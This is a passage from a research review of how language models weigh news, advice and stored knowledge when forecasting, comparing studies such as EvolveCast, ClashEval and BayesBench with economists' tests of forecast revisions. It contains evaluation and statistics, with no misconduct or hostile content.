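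Schneider and Schramm set out mainly to test deliberation. After the first round, each model saw the forecasts and reasoning of all three members of its group and could revise its own forecast. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | One unit each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
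| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | One unit each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved log loss by 0.020 in the mixed groups with shared information. This improvement was smaller than the estimated effect of full information, but it was statistically significant. The test compared each group with itself on the same question, which reduced the standard error to about 0.008. The evidence is still only modest, because Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

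Copies of one model probably gain nothing from each other because they share the same training and make similar mistakes. The mixed groups also gained no more when each member held a different piece of information than when all three held the same pieces. If the pieces had contained important facts, pooling them should have helped. Alur and colleagues found that a model's combined forecast could be less accurate than a simple average. When the model read ten forecasts and wrote a new one without further research, its Brier score was 0.1168, compared with 0.1140 for the average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers.

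### News that helped on some subjects and hurt on others

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave models news articles instead of condensed comments. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction platforms, removed trivial ones such as a daily coin flip, and sampled 150 of the remaining 392, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

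The table averages the four models' accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which the model's yes or no was right.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

News made almost no difference overall, because gains in finance and sports offset losses in technology and entertainment. Each category had only 25 questions, so the 14-point fall in entertainment amounts to between three and four questions per model. All four models answered the same questions, so one batch of misleading snippets could have lowered several models' scores at once. Another sample might well produce a different pattern.

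Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news and still had a Brier score of 0.40. If every probability had been on the same side of 50% as the model's answer, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. Karkar and Chopra asked the model for a "confidence" between 0 and 1 without specifying whether this meant confidence in its answer or the probability of yes, so they probably scored some confident "no" answers as high probabilities of yes.

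Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and identified three ways in which news turned right answers into wrong ones, one of which they call recency bias. When asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news answered no, with a probability of 0.34. After reading snippets about record highs and analysts raising their targets, it switched to yes, with a probability of 0.54. The correct answer was no.

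Models also gave too much weight to rumours. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 0.85 confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. When given headlines from April and May describing such an increase as likely, it answered yes with 0.65 confidence, although the tariffs had to be in force by the deadline to count.

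The third failure, definition drift, occurs when the search changes how the model interprets the question. One question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news articles, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme and answered yes. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model changed its answer to no.

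The trucking articles were irrelevant and should not have affected the forecast. The other two examples are less conclusive. Record highs are some evidence that an index will rise further, and good evidence sometimes leads to a wrong forecast. Karkar and Chopra picked these cases knowing the outcomes, so the examples show how news can mislead a model but not how often it does.

### Better search, better forecasts

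Doubts about whether search helps language models forecast go back to the first ForecastBench results in 2024, when the best AI system used no news and adding news made the models less accurate. Alur and colleagues suggest this happened because the early systems searched crudely, with a few queries written in advance, and because many had the current market price in the prompt, which already reflects much of the news.

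Their tests support the first explanation. On 498 ForecastBench questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search. Three fixed queries to the weaker of two search providers improved the score only to 0.1217. Letting the model choose each query based on earlier results improved it to 0.1182 with the same provider and to 0.1140 with the better one.

The second explanation fares worse. On the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues tested every combination of search and market price:

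| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Search improved the model's Brier score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. The price was useful but hardly reduced the benefit of searching, although Alur and colleagues interpret the table as showing that it did.

Search helped far more on live markets. For a week in August 2025, the system forecast markets that were still open, so no article could reveal the outcome. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search, slightly better than the market price's 0.1111. Its score without search was 0.3609, much worse than if it had answered 50% to everything. Markets that close within days probably depend on very recent events, which a model without search has no information about.

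*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) found that searching for articles improved the forecasts of all six models tested, which came from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. It counted only questions that began after a model's knowledge cutoff and restricted the search to articles dated before the forecast. Accuracy rose from 58.7% without search to 68.8% with it, and reached 74.7% when the models had articles up to the day before the outcome. Asking the models to map out causes and effects without searching did not help (56.6%), so they mainly lacked facts. Even with good evidence, the models often gave poorly calibrated probabilities. *LEAF* (2026), another benchmark, also reports that text about events improved event forecasts for every model it covers.

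### Predicting what companies will say

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of information on a narrower task, predicting whether a company will use a particular word in its next earnings call, when managers discuss the latest results with investors. GPT-5.1 used information available a week before each call to forecast 856 of these questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on the answers.

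| Information | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.264 | 63.1% |
| Up to 100 news items | 0.237 | 66.2% |
| Transcript of the previous call | 0.204 | 70.0% |
| News and transcript | 0.199 | 70.1% |
| News, transcript and market price | 0.167 | 74.4% |
| Market price alone, without the model | 0.140 | 79.8% |

One old transcript improved the forecasts more than twice as much as 100 news items did, because companies tend to discuss the same subjects in the same words every quarter. When the model already had the transcript, adding the news improved its forecasts very little.

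The last two rows show that a model can have excellent information and still use it badly. GPT-5.1 could have scored 0.140 by repeating the market price, but it scored 0.167 after combining the price with the documents. When Kim and colleagues told it to treat the price as a prior and revise from there, it scored 0.147, better than before but still worse than the price alone. A weighted average of 70% market price and 30% revised forecast scored 0.139. That lead over the market could easily be luck, because it is small and the 856 markets came from just 70 earnings calls.

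### Why the results differ

Relevance explains much of the contrast between the studies. The transcript bore directly on the question, whereas some of Karkar and Chopra's snippets were about the wrong subject. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small forecasting model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the retrieved passages mentioned the right answer and only 26% to 33% when they did not. Not all of this gap is due to retrieval, since an outcome that journalists are already discussing is probably easier to predict.

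Relevant text can also be redundant. In tests on numerical series, *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) found that news reduced the error of an unguided model from 1.162 to 1.043. The researchers then gave the model written rules learned from earlier forecasts and the news that accompanied them. With these rules, adding news increased the error, from 0.761 to 0.776 with one set and from 0.780 to 0.824 with another. The rules may already have contained the useful information in the news, in which case the news only added stories for the model to overinterpret.

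How a system finds and selects its information also seems to matter. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, while the others used 1.0. Bots that searched repeatedly tended to beat those that searched once. But people who build better bots may do many other things differently. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research methods. The bot that used the news service AskNews scored higher than the one that did no research, but the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped.

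Models have more to gain from news on some types of question than on others. In Karkar and Chopra's study, news helped most in finance and sports, where the models had done little better than guessing without it. In geopolitics they were already right 85% of the time, so news could spoil more answers than it could fix. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because categories with unusually low scores in one round tend to improve in the next.

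Stronger models may also make better use of what they read. Of the four models Karkar and Chopra tested, only GPT-5 answered more questions correctly with news than without it (99 out of 150, compared with 94). The other three each answered three to six fewer correctly. Chi and colleagues found that search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by about 15 percentage points and that of the older GPT-4o by about 6. But Gemini 3 Pro gained only 7, so stronger models don't always benefit much more from search.

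Lu and Zhang tested two much smaller open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), on 500 ForecastBench questions. Retrieved news worsened one model's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and the other's from 0.192 to 0.226. Both models became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't, but their scores worsened because the news raised nearly all their forecasts. The first model's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events occurred. A prompt that stressed how rarely such events happen, together with a stricter selection of articles, improved its score to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without news.

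## When do language models ignore what they are given, and when do they overweight it?

An accuracy score cannot show whether a model ignored the news or used it badly. Researchers can find out by comparing each forecast with the one the same model makes without the news. Two studies did this with small open models. The models seemed to neglect the news in one study and gave it far too much weight in the other.

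### Revisions that did not match the crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from Metaculus with a news item. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one most similar to it.

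The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model forecast each question twice, in separate prompts. The first prompt gave the date when the question opened and no news. The second gave a news item's date, title and headline. The researchers then checked whether the model's forecast rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether the Metaculus crowd forecast changed in the same direction between the two dates. They used the crowd rather than the outcome as the standard because news that makes an event more likely should raise a forecast even if the event doesn't happen.

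The models agreed with the crowd's direction only 22% to 35% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving the three reasoning models every news item since the question opened, or the crowd's current forecast. The table shows how often each model's direction matched the crowd's.

| Reasoning model | One news item | All news items so far | One item and the crowd forecast |
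|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| 7 billion | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| 8 billion | 34% | 30% | 31% |

Neither addition helped the two larger models, and the smallest gained very little. The crowd forecast should have been especially useful, because the researchers judged the revisions against it.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. Agreement was no better than chance, however, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they often move in the right direction. But the models could interpret a headline better than their probabilities suggested. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement rose to 47% and 49% for the two larger models.

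The design also made agreement difficult. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest revision they could make was about ten percentage points. If the crowd rose from 60% to 63%, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 out of 10 counted as disagreeing, because the researchers counted any change, however small. They also gave the lowest possible score to any answer in the wrong format, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from formatting errors.

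The crowd had probably learned much more than the models. Its revision covered the whole period from the question's opening to the news item, and its members could read full articles and discuss them. A model that drew the right conclusion from one headline could still disagree with a crowd that had followed the subject for months. Supplying all the earlier headlines should have narrowed this gap, but it made the two larger models more likely to revise when the crowd had not revised its forecast, which looks more like overreaction than neglect.

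The evidence that the revisions were too small is weaker still. As Jhang (2026) notes in *Hearsay or Fact?*, Yuan and colleagues never directly compare how far the models and the crowd moved. They report the squared difference between the two revisions, which averaged about 0.025, or a typical gap of 16 percentage points. That figure does not show which moved further, because if the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that does not move and a model that rises by 20 are equally far off. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%, while a model's top answer still counted as 100%. EvolveCast therefore shows that these models' revisions were largely unrelated to the crowd's, but not that they were too small.

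### News that raised nearly every forecast

Lu and Zhang found that news shifted the forecasts of two similarly sized models too much. Ordinary retrieval worsened the first model's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened.

The formula for the expected Brier score shows how much of the damage the higher average can explain. A forecaster who gave 33% every time would score

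0.15 × 0.85 + (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.160.

A forecaster who gave 49% every time would score

0.15 × 0.85 + (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.243.

These are close to the model's real scores, so the rise in the average is enough to explain nearly all of the harm. A forecaster who always predicted 15% would have scored 0.127, better than either model with or without news.

One likely reason for the rise is that few journalists write about things that are not going to happen, so a search for news about a possible event mostly finds articles that treat it as a real possibility. But balanced articles also raised the forecasts. When Lu and Zhang added five of them on the topic of each question, the average forecast rose by another 3.6 points for the first model and 2.9 points for the second. It rose by 7 points when the first model had the prompt that stressed how rarely such events happen. The Brier score got worse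 each time. Repeating a forecast with the same articles also moved it, by 6 points on average, but such random changes go both ways and should largely cancel in an average over 500 questions.

Fabricated articles moved the forecasts strongly, and about equally whichever publisher was named, although a report from a reliable source should be stronger evidence than the same report from an unknown one. Identical articles raised the first model's forecasts by 21.5 points when the label named a major news agency, 21.2 points when it named an obscure website, and 21.4 points when it named one of the most common outlets in the collection. The system condensed the articles before the model made its forecast, which may have removed the publisher's name.

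These results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues less than they seem to. Lu and Zhang's models received summaries of several articles instead of one headline, and could state any probability. Their forecasts were also judged by a different standard, the actual outcomes. In both studies, the models' revisions depended too little on how strong the evidence was. A model with that weakness will seem to underweight decisive news and overweight worthless news.

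### Hearsay and repetition

Jhang tested the effect of the source more directly, with single sentences instead of articles. The model read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. In a separate prompt, it estimated the probability with one more sentence added, which a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but they suggest this less strongly if a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby.

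Jhang ran 15 combinations of model and settings, including the commercial models gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash. All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by between 16 and 29 percentage points. Introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. In seven combinations, including all those with the three commercial models, the models also moved in the wrong direction more often, so the new wording did more than slightly shrink each revision.

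Models can therefore respond to how they obtained a piece of information, at least when the wording makes it clear, but they seem to be worse at judging which sources deserve trust. Jhang describes a 2026 study in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but reversed that preference when a claim from the less credible source appeared several times. In another 2026 study, models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones barely better than chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. A model that gives weight to repetition will mistakenly count five copies of one newspaper story as five separate reports.

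### Stored knowledge against the prompt

A model draws on what it learned in training as well as on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of what researchers call knowledge conflict: the prompt can contradict what the model learned, documents in the prompt can contradict each other, and the model's stored knowledge can be inconsistent, so that it answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

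An early benchmark, *ClashEval* (2024), measured how often models gave up a correct answer after reading a passage with a wrong one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model's initial answer was wrong and the passage was right, both adopted the passage's answer about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling correct passages from incorrect ones, because it followed fewer of the incorrect passages and about as many of the correct ones.

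Studies have disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when a passage contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to differences in method. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced the correct name in an existing passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, the false passages were fluent and consistent throughout, and models accepted them about 96% of the time. The 2021 passages still contained details that fitted the original name, which gave the models evidence against the wrong one.

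Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 facts, such as who directed a particular film. In one version, the prompt stated a false answer in a single sentence and then asked the question. In another, the conversation began with the model's own earlier answer, followed by the false sentence, which was presented as a new source that contradicted it.

| Model | Adopted the false answer when it came alone | Adopted it after giving its own answer |
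|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% |

Once a model had given its own answer, well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones. The open model Llama 4 Maverick gave up 85% of its answers about the most obscure subjects and 54% of those about the best-known. Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling models to use their own knowledge reduced the share of false answers they adopted from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. A model given a sentence and then a question may reasonably base its answer on the sentence, so accepting a false one was not always a failure of judgment.

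Added text can also make a model abandon what it learned in training without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which adding a passage caused six models to abandon their trained answer in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant to the question. This may be related to the higher forecasts that Lu and Zhang saw after adding balanced articles, although a wrong factual answer and an inflated probability are different errors.

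Forecasting differs from these tests because a model has no stored answer about an event that has not happened yet. But it does have stored facts that may be out of date, such as who holds an office or what a company sells. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that facts that change over time were the hardest to override with new text, and that a fact's tendency to change predicted this difficulty better than its popularity did. This is a problem for forecasting systems, which rely on retrieval to update those facts.

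No one has found a simple mechanism inside the models that controls how much they rely on the prompt versus stored knowledge. Some studies identified attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) that seemed to favour one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which the same heads changed roles when the degree of conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge changed slightly.

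### Clinging to a first answer and giving way to criticism

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models resisted the false sentence more when their own answer was already in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in detail, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

The model first answered a question with two options, such as which of two figures was a city's latitude. It then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the model then gave a final answer. The researchers also varied whether the second prompt showed the model its first answer, which they couldn't do with people because people remember what they said.

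The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, those rates were 85% and 39%. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points on average, even when the advice was blank.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 75% of the time but its own correct answer only 9% of the time, so it was not just copying.

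The same model gave contradictory advice far too much weight. The adviser's stated accuracy determines the likelihood ratio, so the researchers could calculate the correct revision. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The model should multiply its odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7, which gives 12 to 7, or 63% confidence. When its first answer was hidden, the model's revisions after contradictory advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size. A revision that large would lower its confidence in this example to about 37%, and it would change its answer. Its revisions after supporting advice were close to correct, at 1.1 times the correct size.

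A forecaster should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the forecaster's confidence in their own answer. The table compares this rule with what the model did when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is justified below a confidence of | The model usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
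| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question does no better than chance. Some of the switching in that row would have happened without the advice, since the model's answers vary between runs.

The two biases have opposite effects on the model's confidence in its first answer. After contradictory advice, that confidence was 30 points too low on average when the answer was hidden, but 9 points too high when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues found the attachment to a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview as well. GPT-4o also overweighted contradictory advice, but they could not test o1-preview for this because OpenAI did not give access to its internal probabilities.

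Given these results, a forecasting system that keeps its first forecast in the conversation while reading the news may revise too little, while one that starts afresh may give too much weight to whatever contradicts its first view. Over many revisions, attachment to an earlier answer might also contribute to belief entrenchment, a tendency to revise further in the direction one already leaned. Such attachment cannot explain the EvolveCast results, however, because Yuan and colleagues collected the two forecasts in separate prompts.

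### Coin flips and the most recent evidence

Coin flips give an exact standard for judging how models handle a longer run of evidence. If all possible biases of a coin are equally likely at the start, the chance that the next flip lands heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

After three heads in four flips, the right forecast is 4/6, or 67%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it is 76/102, or about 75%.

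In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested how small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B predict coin flips. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect. Those without extra training to follow instructions still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever figure the prompt stated. Models with that training did somewhat better, mostly when the coin always or never landed heads. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the figure. Three flips brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the right answer, although even 100 did not remove the error.

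In another test, the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. The models' forecasts closely followed Bayes' rule, except that older flips gradually lost weight. If each new flip cuts the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, for example, a flip from ten turns ago counts only 35% as much as the latest. Discounting older flips makes sense only if the coin can change. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mostly from bad starting points rather than faulty updating.

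*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the urn experiments of Phillips and Edwards for seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, each model was given the results of 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and forecast the next flip after each one. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models' forecasts could also differ visibly depending on whether the flips came one at a time in a conversation or all together in a single prompt.

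Models can also overreact to the latest number in a series. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reran an experiment first done on people, this time with the open model Qwen3-32B as the participant. The model saw a series of numbers, forecast the next one, and revised its forecasts as each new value appeared. Forecasts it had revised upwards tended to turn out too high, which is a sign of overreaction. The model overreacted in all six types of series. The effect was strongest when a high or low value soon faded and weakest when each change was permanent, as it had been with people.

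Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found models give less weight to information in the middle of a long prompt (the "lost-in-the-middle" effect). An article's influence may therefore depend partly on where the search system puts it in the prompt. Janna Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, noticed that articles several years old often confused models about what was current, even when the prompt included the publication date.

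### Staying close to a supplied consensus

A model that sees a forecast by analysts or a market might simply repeat it. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters used such a forecast. The models read a company's quarterly report and the average forecast of professional analysts, then forecast the company's earnings per share for the next quarter. In one version of the task, the model wrote its own figure. In the other, it wrote an adjustment, which the researchers added to the analysts' average.

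Asking the models for an adjustment brought more of their forecasts within the range of the analysts' own (59.5%, up from 41.1%). But their average error increased, and the rate at which they beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points. Their instructions were to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report gave strong evidence, which partly explains the move towards the consensus.

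Even so, the models often moved far from the analysts' average. A forecast equal to the average would always fall within the analysts' range, but the models' forecasts fell outside it about 40% of the time. In those cases, the models had moved further from the average than any analyst on that side. For companies that few analysts follow, the range may be so narrow that even a small adjustment falls outside it.

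A similar approach helped when Kim and colleagues asked models to predict what companies would say in earnings calls. Starting from the market price made the forecasts better calibrated, especially when the price left the outcome uncertain. Yuan and colleagues' much smaller models did not clearly benefit from seeing the crowd forecast. Whether a supplied consensus helps or hurts can therefore depend on the task.

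Markets may also use late news better than models do. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with a prediction market on 1,367 events, most of them in sports. GPT-5's average Brier score of 0.184 was about the same as the market's 0.187. Several leading models did better than the market long before an event was decided, but the market was more accurate in the last few hours. The benchmark controlled which sources the models received, so they may have done worse near the end either because they lacked the latest news or because they failed to use it.

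### How models compare with people

The table sets the models' behaviour beside the human results.

| Situation | People | Language models | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value in a series of numbers | Overreact | Overreact in the same pattern | Qwen3-32B |
| Advice that contradicts a first answer | Usually move less than halfway | Resist if the answer is visible, give way if it is hidden | Gemma 3, GPT-4o |
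| Repeated draws or coin flips | Usually move too little | Smaller models often move too little, larger ones often too far | Open models, 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| Extra text with no useful evidence | Less extreme predictions, or no change on average | Higher forecasts | Open models, 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Information from a doubtful source | Give it less weight at first | Give hearsay slightly less weight, but may ignore the publisher | Open and commercial models for hearsay, small open models for publishers |

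Language models most closely resemble people in how they overreact to new values, and the model even showed the same differences between types of series. In a second *BayesBench* task, larger models were better at inferring a film viewer's type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how that viewer would rate another film. Fan and colleagues found that people also treat inferring a hidden state and forecasting an outcome as different problems.

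Gemma 3 overweighted criticism, whereas people tend to discount advice and often favour evidence that supports what they already think. The model gave contradictory advice more than twice the weight it deserved and supporting advice about the right weight. It also favoured an answer shown in its prompt, much as people favour their own estimates, but a designer can remove that bias by deleting the line that shows the answer.

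The larger models' errors with coin flips also go against the usual human pattern of exaggerating weak signals and underrating strong ones. A hundred flips are strong evidence about a coin, but those models tended to overreact to them. Balanced articles raised the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's models, while extra facts about companies did not change the business students' average forecast.

Few of these results come from the most capable models available at the time of the study. EvolveCast, the experiments with coin flips and company filings, and Lu and Zhang's experiments all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024. Karkar and Chopra tested four models, including GPT-5, and found examples where rumours and recent trends made forecasts worse, but they chose those examples after the outcomes were known.

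The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from studies by Jhang and by Jeripity Venkata, which show that these models usually move in the right direction, give hearsay a little less weight, and accept a false statement less often after committing to an answer. Neither study measured whether the models moved by the right amount. Jeripity Venkata recorded only which answer a model gave, and nobody knows how far the sentences in Jhang's study should have moved a forecast.

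## What can a forecaster's own revisions reveal?

Nobody knows how far most news stories should move a forecast, but researchers can still look for patterns that a rational forecaster's revisions would not show. A rational forecaster's expected next forecast equals the present one, which is called the martingale property. If an observer can predict the direction of the next revision from past forecasts, the forecaster is misusing information they already have. Economists and computer scientists have developed four tests based on this idea.

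### Revisions that continue in the same direction

The oldest test compares each revision with the one before it:

revision = a + b × previous revision + random error.

For a rational forecaster, a and b are both zero. A positive b usually means the forecaster absorbs news too slowly. Suppose a report justifies raising the chance of a rate cut from 30% to 50%, but the forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each month. The forecast goes to 40%, then 45%, then 47.5%. Each revision is half the size of the last, so b is 0.5, and anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the others. A negative b means the forecaster tends to overshoot and then turn back, as in a move from 30% to 70% and then to 50%.

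Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters processed news slowly, as if they disliked large, rapid changes that would make them look inconsistent. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. If forecasters do smooth their revisions to look consistent, their beliefs respond to news faster than their published forecasts do.

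An average forecast can also move gradually when no individual forecast does. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) found that professional forecasters change their inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts. If ten forecasters raise their forecasts from 2% to 3%, one each month, the average rises by 0.1 percentage points a month for ten months, and each rise predicts the next. The paper reproduces the rare, large revisions with a model of forecasters who follow Bayes' rule but face a fixed penalty whenever they revise.

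### Revisions that predict errors

A second test compares each revision with the error that remains after it:

outcome − new forecast = c + d × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error.

Suppose a forecaster raises some 30% forecasts to 40% and cuts others to 20%. If the events happen 45% of the time after a rise and 15% after a cut, each ten-point revision was five points too small. The slope d is then 0.5, and the forecaster should have moved one and a half times as far. If the events instead happen 35% of the time after a rise and 25% after a cut, d is −0.5, and the forecaster moved twice as far as the evidence warranted.

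*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010; final version 2015) introduced this test. Using data on professional forecasters and others from the US and elsewhere, it found widespread signs that forecasts respond too slowly to new information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko designed the test partly to show whether forecasters are irrational or are rational but lack some of the information. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied it to both individual forecasts and their average, and found that individuals typically overreacted while the average underreacted.

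Both results can hold at once if forecasters have different information. Suppose inflation is 2% on average, and each analyst receives a private clue to next year's rate. The clue equals the true rate plus an error that varies as much as inflation does, so a rational analyst gives it a weight of one half. If inflation is going to be 3%, the clues average 3% and the forecasts average 2.5%. The average forecast has risen by half a point and is still half a point too low, so its slope is 1, even though every analyst used their clue correctly. Averaging many clues cancels their errors, so the average clue should get nearly full weight, but each analyst sees only their own.

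The table shows the slopes in this example when analysts give their clues the right weight, too little or too much.

| Weight on the private clue | Slope for individuals | Slope for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.29 | 0.43 |

In the last row, every analyst overreacts but the average still underreacts, the pattern Bordalo and colleagues found. A crowd forecast is therefore an imperfect standard for judging anyone else's revisions. If members of the Metaculus crowd had different information, the crowd forecast that Yuan and colleagues used as their standard may have moved too little.

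Researchers usually estimate the slope from many years of data, which assumes forecasters keep making the same mistake. A blog post by economic researchers, *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, argues that they don't, because economies change structurally in ways nobody can foresee. If the slope were 0.5 in one decade and −0.5 in the next, forecasters who learned to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

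### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

The test that Augenblick and Rabin devised uses the rule that belief movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average. Their statistic is

excess movement = average squared revision − average fall in p(1 − p).

Researchers can divide the average movement in forecasts by the average fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justifies.

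When a forecaster keeps switching between 50% and 70%, each switch adds 0.04 to movement, and every second switch leaves the forecaster as uncertain as at the start. If the forecaster is rational, a question that opens at 50% should produce total movement of 0.25 on average before the answer is known, and six switches already add up to 0.24. A rational forecaster could meet a long run of contradictory news, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that the chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take 52 switches, is less than 5%. Very little movement on a single question does not prove that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecast can climb to certainty in tiny steps, as with the politician who only has to avoid a gaffe.

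Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who receive 20 clues, each correct 75% of the time, and then learn the answer. At each step, the forecasters give the wrong weight to either their prior or the new clue, as in Grether's regression. The table shows the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty.

| Weight (1 is correct) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
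| Wrong weight on the prior | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Wrong weight on the new clue | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

A ratio above 1 can mean that a forecaster overreacts to news or neglects what they knew before. Neglecting what they knew before has the larger effect, because each new clue reduces the influence of the earlier ones.

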